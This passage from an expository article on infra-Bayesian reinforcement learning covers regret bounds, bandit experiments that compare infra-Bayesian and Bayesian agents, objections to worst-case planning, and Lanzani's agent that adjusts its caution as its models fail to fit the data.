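With many actions, the agent has to explore more deliberately. Appel and Kosoy adapt an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions. In every round, an estimator predicts the observations that would follow each action. The agent then randomises among its actions so that any hypothesis under which it would do badly is one that the next observation is likely to distinguish from the estimate. A quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how large the shortfall per round can still be when a hypothesis differs from the estimate by about ε. The bound is

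regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total squared error of the estimates, α limits the total amount by which they overstate the rewards, and each limit may fail with probability δ.

The bound needs α because an estimate can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose an action's actual reward is 0.8, a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7, and the estimator predicts 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis, so it counts as having no error, but it overstates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

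Appel and Kosoy control both kinds of mistake with a simulated prediction market, whose bettors resemble the gamblers that test whether a robust MDP's bounds still fit. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the market overstates the rewards. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than this total, which limits the mistakes. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, β is about 12.2 for any number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, α is about 470, or 0.047 per round.

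One application is to robust MDPs whose sets of probabilities are unknown. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret grows no faster than

H √(S³AT)

if the expected total reward of an episode is at most 1 under some behaviour that the hypothesis allows. The best earlier bound, which did not assume this, was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with T, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the extra factor of H that comes from the different assumptions, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and four actions, that means 40 million episodes.

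Appel and Kosoy do not give an efficient algorithm, and it is an open question whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting. The theory still assumes that some hypothesis on the list is true, although this is a much weaker assumption for partial descriptions than for complete models.

The theory doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, because the agent starts afresh in every round or episode. *Performance guarantees* describes a version of the a/b example in which the first choice leads to the best or the worst possible rewards forever, so no agent can have low regret in both models. Cohen and Hutter's agent can ask a mentor in such a situation, but infra-Bayesian theory doesn't yet include a comparable method.

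### Two experiments with bandits

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a first working version of an infra-Bayesian agent, for problems without states. When each of its hypotheses contains a single distribution, the agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent. The experiments use hypotheses that contain more than one distribution.

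In the first experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machine arms that pay 1 or 0. At every step, an unknown mechanism resets the chance of winning to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent knows these ranges. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each arm's chance of winning was at a particular end of its range, so some of them pulled arm 1. In the worst case, arm 2 pays an average of 0.3 less per step than arm 1, while arm 1 can pay 0.5 less than arm 2.

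This is a weak test of the theory. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted region would also pull arm 2, since it yields 0.6 on average and arm 1 yields 0.5. It uses the corner priors to illustrate that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the limits do not determine. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here, because its only hypothesis lets the mechanism change at every step.

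The second experiment involves learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, the arms carry no other risk. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more often, but no prior over whether the world is safe or risky, so it plans for the worse of the two.

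| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that acted on a model drawn at random from their posterior did similarly. With the wrong prior, they had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

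The regret figures imply that each run lasted 100 steps and that the trap went off about once in every 100 pulls. In risky worlds, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once and then avoided it. In safe worlds, which have no trap, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4. The median regret of 39.6 therefore means that the agent typically pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 steps to avoid a possible trap.

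By the same figures, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward should avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that gave safe and risky worlds equal weight would therefore have been cautious too, but the experiment didn't include one. In both experiments, the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses covered the true world, so neither shows what happens when they don't.

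### Is the worst case too bad to plan for?

An obvious objection to planning for the worst case is that the worst case can be almost arbitrarily bad and have little to do with the decision at hand. You might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but you wouldn't choose a career on that assumption. An agent that can't list everything that might happen also can't know what the worst case is.

Kosoy replies that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis can plan accordingly. In her view, the agent is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn.

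The prior also keeps hopeless hypotheses from determining what the agent does, as it did with the dealer who declares every guess wrong. If an agent gives some weight to a meteor strike that kills it whatever it does, its choice in an ordinary bandit problem stays the same. Without a prior, the agent might spend its time saying goodbye instead, because nothing else would be worth doing before the strike.

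This reply works for the meteor, but not for every extreme hypothesis. In the coin game, the hypothesis that "anything can happen" affects the decision, because staying out is safe and betting is not. The agent stays out if that hypothesis has a weight above 1/11. The agent's caution therefore depends on its weights and on how specific its other hypotheses are.

*Performance guarantees* describes a subtler problem. A regret bound ensures that the agent gets at least what a true hypothesis guarantees. If the world turns out better than that, the agent can waste the difference without violating the bound. Suppose you know that a hot stove burns, and you expect the worst from everything else. If you then find a coin that is worth more to you than avoiding a burn, you could touch the stove and still be better off than your hypothesis led you to expect.

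The following sequence of bits shows how much protection a partial description gives. Suppose the bit at position n is good, and earns the agent 1, if n is divisible by the square of a prime, such as 4, 9 or 25. About 39.2% of positions are good. No model with finitely many states generates this sequence, so a policy can have low regret in all such models and still make a pointless mistake at every step on this sequence.

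Now suppose the agent's hypothesis is that every position divisible by 4 or 9 is good, and that anything can happen elsewhere. This guarantees an average reward of 1/3 per step. If the mistake reduces the reward by 0.5 each time, an agent that always makes it averages −0.108 per step. This is far below the guarantee, so an agent with low regret can't behave this way. If the mistake reduces the reward by only 0.05, the agent still averages 0.342, which is above the guarantee, so the regret bound allows it to make the mistake forever. Adding the multiples of 25 to the hypothesis raises the guarantee to 0.36, which rules out that behavior as well.

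More detailed hypotheses therefore give more protection, but nobody has worked out how detailed they need to be for an agent in the real world. One possible shortcut is a hypothesis that limits the average loss from everything the agent can't explain, but that average needs a time frame. A long enough run of bad luck will exceed any limit over a fixed number of steps, and an agent would need much of its life to test a limit that covers its whole life.

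### A fear that fades

Lanzani's agent deals with misspecification in a different way. It keeps a short list of complete models and an ordinary posterior μ over them, but it worries that all of them are wrong. It scores each action a by

Σ_q μ(q) min_p { E_p[u(a)] + R(p‖q)/λ }

For every model q on the list, nature may substitute another distribution p, subject to a penalty that rises with the relative entropy R(p‖q), a measure of how far p departs from q. The number λ measures the agent's concern about misspecification. If λ is close to 0, the penalty is too large for any substitution to be worthwhile, and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If λ is very large, nature can bring about almost any outcome that is possible under q.

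The agent sets λ by checking how well its models explain the past. After t observations,

λ = (1/ct) × ln(highest likelihood under any distribution / highest likelihood under any model on the list)

where c is a positive constant. The first likelihood comes from a much larger family of distributions that includes the true one. If some model on the list is correct, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so λ tends to 0. Otherwise it settles at a positive level. The monitors for robust MDPs raise an alarm when a set stops fitting, whereas this agent becomes more cautious by degrees.

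In the coin game, the best distribution after many tosses has a heads probability of 0.6, and the best model on the list has 0.4. The logarithm then grows by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

per toss, so λ settles at about 0.081/c. If we solve nature's problem for a bet on tails, we find that the bet scores below 0 once λ exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.405. An agent with c below 0.2 therefore stops betting on tails and stays out, which saves it 0.2 per toss. If 0.6 were on its list, its concern would fade and it would bet on heads, earning 0.2 per toss.

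Lanzani proves that this rule has two properties for a suitable c. The agent's long-run average is nearly as high as what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, even if all its models are wrong. It is also nearly as high as that of the best action if one of the models is almost exactly right. An ordinary Bayesian can lack the first property, as in the coin game, and an agent that always plans for the worst model on its list can lack the second. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, and the right c differs from problem to problem.

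Lanzani shows that if λ grows much more slowly or much faster than the rule prescribes, there are problems in which the agent lacks at least one of the two properties. If no model on the list is right and the agent's behaviour settles, a very lenient agent ends up as a Bayesian who trusts the best-fitting model, while a very demanding one ends up planning for the worst outcome that its models do not exclude.

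An agent that follows the rule may never settle on one policy. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy. When a central bank follows a cautious policy, its models explain the results well, so its concern fades and it tries a more aggressive policy. Its models explain those results badly, so its concern returns and it goes back to the cautious policy.

Lanzani's agent does not require anyone to work out in advance which partial descriptions of the world might be true. But its guarantee is modest if its models are wrong. It earns 0 in the coin game, while an infra-Bayesian agent that relies on the hypothesis that heads has a chance of at least 0.55 would bet on heads and earn 0.2.

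Lanzani also assumes that each action has fixed chances of producing each outcome. Suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, and the agent's list includes a model in which heads has probability 1/2. No distribution with fixed chances fits the tosses better, so the agent's concern fades even though it has missed the alternation. An agent that has learned the hypothesis "every second toss lands heads" could bet on those tosses, skip the others, and earn 0.5 per toss.
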